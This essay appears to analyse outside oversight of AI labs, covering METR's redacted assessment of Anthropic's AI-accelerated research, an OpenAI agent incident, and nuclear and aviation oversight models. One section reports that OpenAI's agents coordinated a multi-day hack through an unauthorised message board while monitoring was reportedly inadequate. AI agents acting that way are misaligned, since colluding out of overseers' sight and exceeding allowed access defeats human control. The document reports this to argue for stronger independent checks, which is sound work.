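METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading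 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was not a lie if Anthropic's best estimate really was below two, but it left out the doubt that mattered most to a reader. The same difference between honesty and candour divided OpenAI's board and Altman. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

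White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions about the acceleration. Five days after METR published them, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR the private version, because METR could not have found the discrepancy without it. Anthropic had also given METR access again after earlier criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's February risk report but did not think the report adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about risk. By October, Anthropic was giving METR's researchers employee-level access, as Abdullahi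 (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

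This is a serious reason to redact, because if METR had described a better way to train models, every competitor could have used it, and AI development would have sped up further. But readers cannot tell whether a given redaction protected such a secret or only spared the company embarrassment.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text in November. White refused on 4 December, writing, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." She called this a trade-off that the company would keep assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted the case against publication but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that labs were putting competition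 ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that a confidential copy would answer most of the stated objection, although a parliamentary committee might leak it and would need technical help to judge the contents. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but thinks the US Congress should subpoena the full version.

Six weeks before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wanted evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. The November assessment falls short of that standard, because readers can examine the benchmark calculations but have to trust METR for much of the rest.

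### The inquiry at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood inquiry into the Hugging Face incident was smaller. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, both METR staff, carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood contractor. They found that OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident around the same time. Mowshowitz compared the two in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He thought OpenAI's report described some sensible repairs but mostly confirmed what people already knew, with little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. The outside report shocked him because it described the agents' conduct in much more alarming detail.

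METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was, as its title says, brief. OpenAI decided whether to let the investigators in and gave them internal records to examine. Cotra later acknowledged that they had published their methods but not their code or the prompts they used to analyse the records. Because they studied the agents' behaviour, they could not establish how executives had responded to a warning, reportedly given by two employees months earlier, that monitoring was inadequate.

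Access also depends on the lab's continued goodwill. NPR reports that Altman promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, the investigators' technical contact. OpenAI denies that it was punishing him for raising concerns and says it still wants outside evaluators, but evaluators cannot force it to give them access.

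*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic, too, turned down an evaluator, declining in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. White wrote in December that the company greatly values its work with Britain's AI Security Institute and wants to continue it.

A few outsiders can therefore check some of what a lab does, if the lab agrees and mostly on its terms, so it is too strong to say that none can. Everyone else has to rely on those outsiders' judgement. This correction doesn't change the conclusion, because METR's work is itself an outside check. METR reported what Anthropic had left out of its public report, which is a reason to want more such work rather than to rely on the lab alone.

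### Whether crises are a fair sample

Defenders of the labs can object that crises are unrepresentative. Directors and executives make thousands of decisions that nobody leaks or testifies about, and most of those decisions may be careful. This is a good objection to concluding from the crises that labs are usually badly run.

It is less effective against the argument for outside checks, because overseers matter most in unusual cases. Suppose a lab makes 500 decisions a year that affect safety, and its executives properly inform the directors about 495 of them, or 99%. If the other five include the year's largest release and a security breach, the directors have still missed what they most needed to know.

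Crises can also exaggerate the problem, because angry people remember the worst episodes and reporters look for them. Insider accounts from crises are therefore much better evidence that a particular check can fail than of how often it fails.

### Whether the labs have changed

OpenAI has a larger board than in 2023, a safety committee that can stop a release and a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he praised the August edition for revealing alarming failures that the company did not have to disclose. These disclosures are evidence of trustworthiness, since a company that cared only about its reputation would have left them out. His praise was conditional on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst failures.

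Outsiders prompted some of the most important changes. OpenAI said it decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control after talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to challenge its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the safety committee would keep its authority to halt releases. OpenAI had announced the committee two days after Toner and McCauley's article appeared. Altman sat on it until September 2024, and it became a more independent check only after he left.

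Leaders have also backed down without being legally required to, as Brockman did over his political donations. OpenAI twice paused some of its work in 2026. Anthropic may have gone further. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a question on 30 November from David Reed, a Conservative MP, about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister's answer did not address the decision, so the exchange does not show why Anthropic paused the release or for how long.

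These cases count against the view that labs never restrain themselves. But OpenAI dropped its exit terms after a reporter published them, Brockman faced objections from staff, and the OpenAI pauses followed accidents. A lab that corrects itself after exposure shows that it responds to pressure. To show that it would restrain itself without pressure, it would need a record of sacrifices made before anyone outside knew of the problem. Anthropic says it delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security, which might be an example.

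### Failures of state oversight

Governments can be bad overseers too. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, relied too heavily on Boeing to check its own 737 MAX. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor lid. Federal inspectors had missed the damage for years. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company wanted to keep limits on military use that the government wanted to remove.

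Regulators may also lack people with the expertise to evaluate frontier AI. Barkett and colleagues argue that this expertise builds up inside AI labs, and that outside bodies fall further behind each year. Governments that want it often turn to people with ties to the industry. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, raised the case of Matt Clifford. He chairs ARIA, a public body that funds research, and intended to stay on while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would manage the conflict. She did not accuse Clifford of misusing any information.

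These failures are a strong argument against replacing self-governance with state control. They are a weaker argument against adding an outside check, because two flawed checks can be much better than one. Suppose a lab's directors miss one dangerous decision in five, and an outside evaluator misses one in four. If they miss different things for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same decision only once in twenty times:

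1/5 × 1/4 = 1/20

But if the same executives brief the evaluator and show it only what they showed the directors, it will tend to miss the same decisions, and the combined figure could stay close to one in five. This was much of the problem at Boeing. An outside check is valuable to the extent that it gets its information independently of the people it is checking.

### Peer inspection in the nuclear industry

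The US nuclear industry combines self-governance with state regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission criticised both the industry and its regulator. The companies that ran the reactors then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies visits a plant, watches people work and grades the results. INPO does not publish the grades, but it has announced them to the industry's chief executives as a group, and the industry's insurer has used them in setting premiums.

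The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, which gave each company a strong reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The owner's top executives left the following year, after INPO criticised them again. Managers took INPO's warnings more seriously once they knew that the government could close a plant.

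AI labs lack most of what made peer inspection work in the nuclear industry. Electricity companies mostly served separate regions and could teach one another without losing customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic would learn the secrets of OpenAI's main competitor. Cotra notes that labs find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information privately. Nuclear inspectors also had decades of engineering to draw on, while there is no settled way to measure whether an advanced model might escape human control. No American regulator can order a lab to stop training a model the way the nuclear regulator can order a reactor to shut down.

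The labs share some of the nuclear companies' vulnerability, since a catastrophe at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But a smaller accident at one lab may help its competitors, which could gain its customers and staff.

### Accident investigation in aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Congress separated it completely from the transport department in 1974 so that it could criticise the FAA. It can subpoena records and witnesses. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but the board writes the analysis and publishes its findings. It cannot make rules, but the transport department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Courts may not use the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages, which gives the people involved less reason to hide their mistakes.

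NASA has run a separate system for reporting aviation near misses since 1976. Pilots and controllers report confidentially, and those who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Investigators therefore learn about many dangerous situations before anybody dies.

Barkett and colleagues recommend AI evaluators modeled on the NTSB, with access that does not depend on a lab's cooperation, funding from outside the labs, and the freedom to publish what they find. METR meets the funding condition fairly well. According to its *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does not meet the other two, since it needs an invitation and has had to accept redactions.

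| | US nuclear plants | US aviation | AI labs, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets inside | Peers by agreement; the regulator by right | The NTSB, with power to subpoena | METR and others, mostly by invitation |
| What they measure against | Detailed operating standards | Certification and operating rules | Mostly each lab's own framework |
| What the public sees | The regulator's findings, but not INPO's grades | The investigators' findings | Whatever remains after redaction |
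| What follows a bad finding | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible closure | Recommendations that officials must answer | Embarrassment, and sometimes legal action |

Governments now have some legal powers over AI labs. California's SB-53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office demand documents and evaluate models. But neither law creates an independent investigator that examines every serious incident and publishes its findings.

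Aviation accident investigations can also be slow. The first 737 MAX crash was in October 2018, and the second came less than five months later, long before investigators finished their report on the first. AI labs can train and release several models in the time a thorough inquiry takes. An accident board would help with failures that a lab and the people around it can survive, but it would need the power to issue urgent warnings before it had established every cause.

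### Which outside checks would help

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, sums up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommends combining whistleblower protection with outside evaluation, published information and a system for reporting harm. These sources can correct one another. For example, an employee may know that a test went badly but not whether other labs have had the same problem. An evaluator can compare labs but may need the employee to say which test to ask about.

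Outside checks can also improve what a lab writes even before anyone inspects it. If Anthropic's staff expect METR to read both versions of the next risk report, they have a reason to make the public version match the private one more closely. This works only if labs cannot choose when to give evaluators access. A guaranteed right of access would also make it harder for a lab to favour the most lenient evaluator.

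Giving evaluators more access would carry some risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that held several labs' secrets would attract much more capable thieves, so a law granting this access would also have to set strict security standards for evaluators.

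Redaction needs an outside check as well. METR agreed to the terms and Anthropic has an interest in the answer, so neither is well placed to convince the public that a particular cut was necessary. An official with a security clearance and no stake in either organization could read the full text and state which cuts protect a technique that competitors could copy. The lab would then have to publish everything else.
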